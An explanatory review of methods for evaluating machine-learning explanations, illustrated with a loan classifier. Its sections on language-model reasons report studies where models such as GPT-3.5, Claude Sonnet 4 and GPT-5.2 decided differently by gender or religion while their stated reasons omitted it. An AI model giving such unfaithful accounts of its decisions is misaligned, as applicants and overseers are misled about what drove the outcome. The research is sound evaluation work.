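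Choosing a different replacement value can reduce the problem. For tables, Schiller and colleagues draw the replacement from the training data, taking the other features into account, and for images they blur the region instead of blanking it. However, this may remove less information. If most applicants with the same debt and credit history have missed payments, a realistic replacement for "missed payments" will usually be "yes" again. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where removing scattered pixels loses very little information because the surrounding pixels still show what was there. They therefore remove whole squares.

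Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution in 2019, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It tests an attribution method across a whole dataset:

1. Compute the attributions for every training and test case.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked features in each case with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.

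The new classifier is trained on data with gaps like these, so the gaps no longer differ from its training data. If accuracy falls a long way, the explanation method found features that carried useful information.

ROAR evaluates a different classifier from the one in use. Suppose the lender's records also contain a "late fees" column that always matches missed payments, and the original classifier ignores it. An explanation that correctly names missed payments will score badly, because the retrained classifier can use late fees instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures whether the information in the named features was replaceable. This matters to someone choosing what data to collect, but it is weak evidence about why a particular applicant was rejected. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each attribution method and each share of removed features needs its own round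 of training. Removing features can also leak information, because if the method picks different features for different classes, the new classifier can use the pattern of missing features to recognise the class.

### Stability

An explanation can be faithful for one applicant and still change sharply for another who is almost identical. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by no more than a distance r:

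max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The bars stand for distance, usually the square root of the sum of squared differences. A closely related measure, the local Lipschitz constant, divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the two inputs and takes the largest result. This lets evaluators compare cases at different distances.

Three possible applicants differ from the loan applicant in one answer. Their Shapley values, calculated in the same way, are below.

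| Applicant | D | M | H | Distance from the original explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (D, M, H) | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.283 | – |
| Without debt | 0 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.22 |
| Without missed payments | 0.250 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.39 |
| Without short history | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.37 |

If one changed answer counts as one unit, both measures equal 0.39. The explanation should change here, despite looking unstable, because the lender would approve the loan without the missed payments. A stability figure is evidence of a bad explanation only when the classifier behaves in much the same way for both inputs. The comparison with the applicant without debt is fairer, since the score moves by only 0.10 and the decision stays the same.

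Stability also doesn't measure faithfulness. A lender that sent every applicant the same three numbers would be giving perfectly stable explanations, and Yeh and colleagues prove that no explanation can do better on this measure. They also show that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs, which makes it more stable, can also make it more faithful, as measured by lower infidelity, if the averaging is moderate.

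A classifier with many features has too many neighbouring inputs to check them all, so evaluators take a random sample and report the largest change in the explanation. This may miss the worst case. Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, can also give different explanations for the same input when run twice, so evaluators often test repeatability separately by running the method with several random seeds.

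### Complexity

Complexity measures quantify how much a reader has to take in. For a decision tree, the usual measure is the number of leaves. A tree for the lender's rule that checks missed payments and then credit history needs three leaves, while a tree that checks debt first needs six to make the same decisions. The count is correctly lower for the first tree, but it doesn't measure the length of the path for one applicant, which can be short even in a very large tree, or whether the questions make sense to a reader. A three-leaf tree that asks about an unexplained "risk factor 7" would be hard for anyone to follow.

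The simplest count for an attribution is the number of non-zero features, but it treats a contribution of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5. Entropy takes the sizes into account. The evaluator divides the absolute value of each attribution by the sum of the absolute values to get shares p, then calculates −Σ p log₂ p. The result is 0 when one feature has the entire share and rises to log₂ n when n features have equal shares. The applicant's Shapley values have an entropy of 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three features. The version by Létoffé and colleagues, which gives missed payments and short history 0.5 each and debt nothing, has an entropy of 1 bit.

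An attribution that assigned the whole denial to debt would be less complex than both, with one non-zero feature and an entropy of 0. Low complexity is useful only if the explanation is also faithful. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that counts aren't comparable across kinds of explanation. For example, it isn't clear how to compare a model that uses five features with one that compares each case to five typical examples.

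### The Co-12 list and Quantus

Researchers who propose a new explanation method have so many measures to choose from that they could easily report only the ones that favour it. Meike Nauta and colleagues surveyed papers that evaluate explanations with numbers and sorted the measures under twelve desirable properties, known as Co-12. Schiller and colleagues use four of these properties, and the measures above fit under them.

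| Co-12 property | What it requires | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation matches the classifier's behaviour | Infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion curves, ROAR |
| Consistency | The same input gets the same explanation | Differences between repeated runs |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Max-sensitivity, local Lipschitz constant |
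| Compactness | The explanation is small | Leaves, non-zero features, entropy |

"Correctness" here is what most authors call faithfulness. Schiller and colleagues leave out the other eight properties because they depend on the application, need users to evaluate them, or are conceptually hard to apply to explanations of uncertainty.

Anyone can run these measures using software toolkits. Quantus, one of the most comprehensive, has more than 30. According to a survey that Schiller and colleagues cite, it covers only six of the twelve Co-12 properties, though that is more than the other toolkits compared. Another toolkit, OpenXAI, includes two measures similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. As Shanklin and colleagues describe them, one tests whether disturbing the highest-ranked features changes the prediction a lot, and the other tests whether disturbing the remaining features changes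 it only a little.

These lists help find gaps in an evaluation, but they are less useful for producing a single grade because even measures of the same property can conflict, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do in the loan example.

### Reasons written by language models

A lender can also give a language model a written description of the applicant and ask it to approve or deny the loan and state its reason. The answer might be "Denied because of missed payments and a short credit history", which is easier to read than a table of Shapley values. But the model produces this sentence the same way it produces any other text, so nothing guarantees that the stated reason affected the decision.

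Researchers test the reasons a model gives for its own labels by editing the input, much as they test attributions. If the model lists the words that mattered, the evaluator deletes them and checks whether the label changes. If the model writes a counterfactual, the evaluator feeds that text back in, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

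Explanations in ordinary sentences need a different test. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting a random word into the input. If the label changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation is unfaithful. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model decides whether a passage about a man sweeping the ground implies that he is outdoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" raised the model's probability for "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%, but its explanation mentioned the sweeping and not the colour.

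A model can pass this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that made no difference. One of their measures is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the label and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating the whole input doesn't improve this score, because a good score requires mentioning words that changed the label more often than those that didn't.

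They found that correlation has its own weakness. Random words seldom change a label. On one dataset, they changed the label given by a model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) only 1.4% of the time. When influential words are this rare, mentions of other words dominate the result and short explanations look more faithful. The researchers therefore asked for explanations of several lengths, plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information about influence. Across 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations. But the researchers tested everyday tasks, such as spotting a sentence that defies common sense, and they warn that models may do worse when people would disapprove of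 the true reason.

### Editing a whole concept

Reasons for a decision about a person usually refer to things like age or experience, so inserting odd adjectives tests them poorly. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each question so that only one concept changed. They correlated how much each concept affected the answers with how often the explanations cited it.

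In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlations were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The samples are too small to rank the models. On the bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The individual cases are more informative than the scores because they show which concept the explanations left out.

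Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a larger search for omitted reasons. They used a language model to generate concepts that might influence decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions. For each concept, they created pairs of inputs that differed in it and tested whether the decision flipped significantly more often in one direction than in the other. They reported a concept that passed this test as a hidden influence if the model being tested cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decisions differed.

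The study tested seven models, using 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it called the ratio a serious obstacle when rejecting one, but said good credit outweighed it when approving the other.

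The 12.4% probably slightly underestimates how faithful the explanations were. Any rewording can change the decision on a borderline application, so some of the pairs may have flipped for reasons unrelated to religion, and leaving religion out of those explanations would be correct. These chance flips can't account for the 3.7 points, since they would occur about equally in both directions.

### Asking a language model what would change its decision

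Counterfactuals are easier to check than other reasons because the evaluator only has to run the model again. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used classification tasks small enough to get a decision on every possible case, as in the loan table. In one task, the models used only age and education, which gave 1,920 combinations, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers therefore knew the smallest change that would flip each decision.

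Seven models were asked for counterfactuals in two ways. When asked for any change that would flip the decision, they gave changes that worked 97% of the time on the income data but were often far larger than necessary. For example, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest permitted value for every feature in 46% of cases when asked how a house could be predicted to cost more than $1.5 million. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models succeeded only 36% of the time on the income data, because they usually changed too little. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

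An explanation that tells a denied applicant what would have led to approval can fail in two ways. The changes can be too large to be useful, as in "You would have been approved with no debt, no missed payments and a long history", which is true but useless. Worse, the explanation can suggest a small change that doesn't lead to approval. A success rate, meaning the share of suggested changes that lead to approval, should therefore always be reported with a measure of how large the changes were.

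Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found better results on text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten models edited film reviews to reverse their own judgement of whether the review was positive, and short passages to reverse a judgement about what followed from them. With a plain request for minimal edits, the success rate on film reviews ranged from 3% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 94% for one with 72 billion. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points on average with each doubling in model size.

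That trend can't continue, and most of the gain came among the smaller models. Between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the rate rose from 92% to 94% on reviews and fell from 95% to 94% on the other task. This may be why Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability, since their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" will reverse most judgements of a review, whereas finding the age at which a prediction changes requires knowing the model's own threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but had no way to find the smallest edit that worked.

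They also asked the models to list the decisive words before editing. In 15 of 20 settings, this gave the best match with the evidence human annotators had marked. But it didn't consistently make the edits more successful, so a reason can become more convincing to people without becoming more faithful.

### Predicting the model's next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view of these explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their observers were five other language models, so the test needs no people. Each observer saw a case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to a second case that differed in at most two features. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement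 that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations drew partly on something specific to that model.

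Explanations are informative on average, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. A lender could not rely on an individual explanation with an error rate like this.

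Such tests must subtract the accuracy the observer achieves without an explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may predict a classifier's output on familiar data simply from prior knowledge of the right answer. For example, an observer that already treats missed payments as a bad sign could predict many of the lender's denials even if the explanation were empty.

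Kim and colleagues also studied language models that explain a different model, as a lender's chatbot might explain its loan classifier. Their system splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and rerunning the model being explained, and removes the claims that fail. They tried it on 41 scenarios with models that play a survival game. Predictions derived from the explanations were correct 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. The checking step is simple to apply to a classifier. If a draft attributed the applicant's denial to debt, the system would set debt to "no" and rerun the classifier. The score would be 0.80, which is still a denial, so the system would delete the claim.

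## Do explanations help people understand and use a classifier?

A lender can show that its explanations are faithful without knowing whether a loan officer understands them. Researchers test understanding by giving people a task that a good explanation should make easier and comparing their results with and without the explanation. Four tasks are common.

| Task | What the participant does | What success can show |
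|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the classifier's decision on a new case | The participant has a working idea of how the classifier behaves |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees a case and its decision, then predicts the decision after a change to the case | The participant knows what the decision depended on |
| Error detection | Judges whether a decision is wrong | The explanation helps with oversight, although the participant's own knowledge also counts |
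| Joint decision | Makes the final decision with the classifier's advice | The person and the classifier do better together, for whatever reason |

Doshi-Velez and Kim described both simulation tasks in 2017, though in their counterfactual version people say what change would produce a given decision.

In the loan example, a faithful explanation can fail to help with either simulation task. Suppose an officer knows only the starting score of 0.10 and the Shapley values for the applicant with all three marks against them: 0.208 for debt, 0.308 for missed payments and 0.283 for a short history. The obvious way to predict decisions for other applicants is to add the values for each applicant's marks to the starting score. Someone with debt and missed payments would then score 0.62, a denial, but the classifier gives 0.45 and approves. The sums predict the right decision for six of the eight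 kinds of applicant. An officer who has never seen the classifier and guesses that two marks mean a denial also gets six right.

In the counterfactual task, an officer using the sums would predict that the applicant would still be denied after losing any one of the three marks, but this is true only for debt. An officer who knows the lender's rule gets every case right in both tasks. Guessing alone can score 75%, so simulation tests with people need a comparison without explanations, as tests with language models do.

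### Transparent models with few or many features

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four early experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. This was a regression task rather than classification, and the researchers warn that classification might give different results.

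In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked with one of four versions of the model or with no model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same twelve test apartments, and the two- and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of them. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

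People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-feature version, even though both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers made up the last apartment to exploit a weakness in the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

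Later experiments narrowed down why seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The results were much the same with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made their corrections worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their corrections and removed the significant difference between the transparent and opaque models. The researchers suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. If so, a lender that shows its officers how the classifier works should also flag unusual applicants.

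### Predicting a classifier's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested more directly whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. They tried to prevent participants from predicting it correctly without understanding the classifier. LIME displays the predicted score, so participants could read the answer off the explanation. In the forward task, they therefore explained some cases and tested participants on others. Participants could also predict an accurate classifier's output just by classifying the cases correctly themselves, so they chose test cases half of which the classifier got wrong.

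The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with two classifiers, one that predicted whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward task, students studied 16 examples and predicted the classifier's output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output on the same new cases again. In the counterfactual task, students predicted the output for edited versions of cases they could see, first without explanations and then with them.

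The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction
- a prototype method, which points to a similar typical example
- a path of small edits leading to the opposite decision
- a combination of all four

The 2,166 predictions showed only two clear gains. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from 71% (95% interval about 2 to 20 points), and the prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual task by 10 points from 63% (95% interval about 1 to 18 points). Even these gains are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance if no explanation helped. The combination of methods produced no clear gain, although students rated it among the best.

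### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

Explanation methods differ in appearance and length as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied faithfulness alone. The researchers showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere in the curve had no effect on the class. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that mattered, but for some groups the researchers shifted the heatmap to cover only part of that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

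| Overlap between the heatmap and the true region | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness clearly matters here, since people with the 70% and 55% heatmaps did little better than guessing. The experiment was too small to show whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold below which additional errors do no further harm, but the levelling off may only mean that accuracy was already close to chance.

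Of the 51 participants who had a perfectly faithful heatmap, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many of the others scored near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. Testing people's predictions and asking them to state the rule would therefore give different results for nearly half of the best participants. Some of the other 11 may have understood more than they could say, because shapes are hard to put into words.

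### Plausible explanations and satisfied users

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. If a letter attributed the postcode classifier's denial to missed payments, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. The LIME explanation that listed "Posting" as a sign of atheism was implausible, but an evaluator who rejected it for that reason would have missed a fault in the classifier.

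Asking people how good an explanation is mostly measures its plausibility. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that users tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people with the least faithful heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect ones. Participants' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and mostly hardly at all otherwise. Participants could not tell when a heatmap was in the wrong place, because the shifted ones looked just like the others.

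Hase and Bansal had found much the same. Their students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point loss in accuracy to a 5.2-point gain, so the ratings did not predict which explanations worked. Satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding, though it is worth measuring if the aim is to reduce complaints.

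A greater sense of understanding can accompany worse decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that explanation interfaces increased people's trust and their sense of understanding, and that these feelings partly explained why they relied too much on the AI.

### Over-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means following a classifier's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. To measure them, researchers can have people decide alone, show them the advice, and then let them change their answers. Two ratios summarise the result. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the classifier was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the classifier was wrong.

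Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications. Working alone, the officer is right on 70 and the classifier is right on 80. The officer changes a decision only when the classifier disagrees.

| First decision and advice | Cases | Finally right, without explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the classifier right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 8 | 5 |
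| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 81 |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 80%, while relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 50%. Accuracy improves by three points, but the officer now follows the classifier's wrong advice in five of the ten disagreements where the officer was right at first, up from two. The explanations have only made the officer more willing to follow advice, which raises accuracy because the classifier is right in two thirds of the disagreements. If each side had been right in 15 of the 30 disagreements, the same ratios would have given an expected accuracy of 79.5% with or without explanations. An officer who could always tell which side was right would reach 90%.

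A joint accuracy figure should therefore come with both ratios. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

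Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's may also change how they behave. In the apartment experiments, people who made their own estimates first were no worse at correcting a transparent model than an opaque one. Loan officers who see the classifier's advice as soon as they open a file may rely on it more than people do in a study that asks for their own decision first.

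### What explanations add to the classifier's advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a unit based on how much accuracy varies from person to person. They did better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would raise their accuracy by about 0.9 points.

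Even that estimate may be too high. The four studies with a high risk of bias showed a gain of 0.28, while those with a low risk showed 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The gain was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these kinds of explanation were not significant.

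In classification, as in the apartment experiments, a model's advice therefore helps people, but showing them how the model works adds little on average. Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so these figures concern how well people use a classifier rather than how well they understand it. The finding that transparency makes people worse at catching errors is less secure, since it disappeared when the procedure changed.

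An average near zero can also hide cases where explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) argues that earlier experiments often used unrealistic tasks or people without the relevant expertise, and reports gains among experts doing real job tasks. The benefit also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation tested helped people detect deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in that task the explanations contained little that people couldn't work out for themselves. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

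### Whether people understand the features

An explanation can also fail because the reader doesn't know what a feature means. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a lender that says it rejected an applicant because of low "income" and "character". Most applicants know what income is, but "character" could mean many things.

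Their scale is a questionnaire with eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, each rated from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether people understand what the feature means, how it is measured, and why it would be relevant to the outcome. The researchers developed the scale with 1,440 people, who rated nine features from medicine, hiring and lending, including debt and credit score. A developer would give the questionnaire to a sample of the intended audience and average the answers for each feature.

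The scale measures what people believe they understand. An applicant may feel sure they know what "debt" means without knowing whether the lender counts a mortgage. To test whether applicants understand the term, the lender would have to ask them to calculate their own debt.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used understandability scores to choose features before training. They used two datasets, one on customers leaving a telephone company and one on medical signs of smoking. For each, they found the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. They trained a classifier on those five and compared it with one trained on the five most informative features. In the smoking data, age and weight replaced serum creatinine and a feature listed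 only as "Gtp".

The choice barely affected balanced accuracy (the share of correct decisions in each class, averaged across classes), which differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on both datasets. The limit of five features may have reduced accuracy more, since classifiers using all 24 features of the smoking data averaged 83%, compared with about 75% for both five-feature versions.

It is less clear whether the explanations improved. When 60 people chose which of two explanations they understood better, they chose the one with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and 71.5% for the smoking data. When 59 others rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the averages differed by only 1.0 and 0.1 points, neither significantly. Side-by-side choices are more sensitive, but they still measure preference, and no participant had to predict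 what the classifier would do.

### Why human studies are necessary but not enough

ISO/IEC defines explainability relative to an audience, so only evidence about that audience can show that a classifier is explainable. Low complexity or high faithfulness scores can't replace this evidence, since people given perfect heatmaps still performed near chance. Study participants also have to resemble the audience, because we can learn little about loan applicants by testing students who have taken a statistics course.

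Human studies can also miss an unfaithful explanation. If a lender's classifier used postcodes but its decisions always matched the lender's written policy, an officer who had read only the policy would pass every simulation test without learning that the classifier used postcodes. Finding the real reason for the decisions requires access to the classifier, or an automatic test that changes only the postcode.

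People also differ widely in their responses, which makes small effects hard to detect. In the 2026 study by Rossberg and colleagues, differences between participants accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings not explained by the type of explanation in the telephone data, and 80% in the smoking data. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.09 standard deviations. Baer and colleagues had about 50 per group and paid each person £3 for a short online task. A study of that kind is affordable, but most lenders could not run one with 3,800 loan officers, and results from one task may not apply to another.

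Some researchers, including Mayne, Kang and colleagues, cut the cost by using language models as the observers. *ConSim* (2025) does this to compare explanations of classifiers. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a classifier's output without using the explanations. A high score is then no better evidence than the 75% that a loan officer can get by guessing.

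## Do the measures agree, and which can be trusted?

Explanations are hard to compare because methods can name different features for the same decision, and measures can rank the same explanations differently. In the loan example, the methods mostly agree. For the applicant with all three marks, Shapley values, LIME and the effect of removing each feature alone all rank missed payments first, short history second and debt third. But the measures disagree. As the single reason for the denial, missed payments score better than debt on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency.

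### When explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost all thought that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

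The researchers turned these habits into measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it has the same position in both. If one explanation of the loan denial put missed payments first and short history second, and another reversed them, feature agreement for the top two would be 1 and rank agreement would be 0.

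They then compared six methods. For a neural network trained on criminal justice data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

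Researchers showed 25 practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. But agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. For example, Shapley values, LIME and single removals all give weight to debt, even though it is irrelevant to the loan decision. Choosing between explanations therefore requires a measure of faithfulness, and the measures need testing too.

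### Testing measures for consistency

Psychologists check a test by asking whether different raters rank people in the same order. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to measures of faithfulness for image classifiers, treating each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. They trained one neural network on small photographs in ten classes and explained its outputs on 10,000 test images using four attribution methods and an edge detector. The edge detector outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's decisions.

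They summarised the consistency of the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, for a deletion measure that replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the most relevant. The same measure scored 0.22 when it used random colours instead.

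The order of deletion mattered even more. SHAP was one of the best methods when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first. When they removed the least relevant first, which should leave the score high if the explanation is good, the ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector marks large areas of flat colour as irrelevant, and replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information.

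When alpha is low, a good average score is a poor guide to which method to trust on the next image. A low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, because one method may really be better on frogs and another on ships. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task, so their results show only that such measures can be unreliable.

Schiller and colleagues ran similar checks on explanations of a model's uncertainty, using data on wine quality and images of handwritten digits. Two of their measures were meant to capture whether uncertainty about a feature shows up in its attribution. One makes a feature's value extreme and checks whether the feature moves up the ranking. The other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of what they should be. The two measures' scores had almost no correlation on either dataset.

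Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a measure could give the same wrong ranking every time. A stronger test uses a classifier whose true explanation is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) trained decision trees on images and applied four measures to explanations taken from the trees. These explanations were faithful by construction, but several of the measures scored them incorrectly.

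### Rebuilding the classifier from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that someone who knows how each feature affects a model should be able to reproduce its predictions. They turn an explanation into a predictor in five steps:

1. Compute the explanation using only the training data.
2. Get one curve per feature, showing its effect at each value. Partial dependence plots already have this form. For SHAP, sort the training cases into 20 groups by the feature's value, average the attributions in each group and join the averages with straight lines. LIME needs one extra step first, because its weights are slopes. Multiply each weight by the difference between the case's value and the feature's average.
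3. Shift each curve so that its average is zero.
4. For a new case, read each curve at the case's value, add the readings together, and add a constant so that the average prediction is right.
5. Compare the results with the model's own predictions on data held back from training.

The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Selbæk and Hammer fit only the constant to the model's predictions, because a flexible learner could recover information that the explanation doesn't contain.

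For the loan classifier, the average score is 0.4125 if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The partial dependence curve for missed payments adds 0.1625 for "yes" and subtracts 0.1625 for "no". The curves for short history and debt add or subtract 0.15 and 0.1125 in the same way. The applicant with all three therefore gets 0.4125 + 0.1625 + 0.15 + 0.1125 = 0.84, close to the true score of 0.90. Across all eight kinds, the squared errors sum to 0.136 and the squared differences from the average sum to 0.629, so R² is 1 − 0.136/0.629 = 0.78. Swapping the "yes" and "no" values for missed payments lowers R² to −0.56.

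The missing 22% comes from interactions, mainly the one between missed payments and short history. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, as they are here, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best reconstruction from separate effects. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that no list of separate effects could describe the model well. The method doesn't measure how well an explanation describes interactions, so it can't score the lender's rule, even though that rule predicts every decision correctly.

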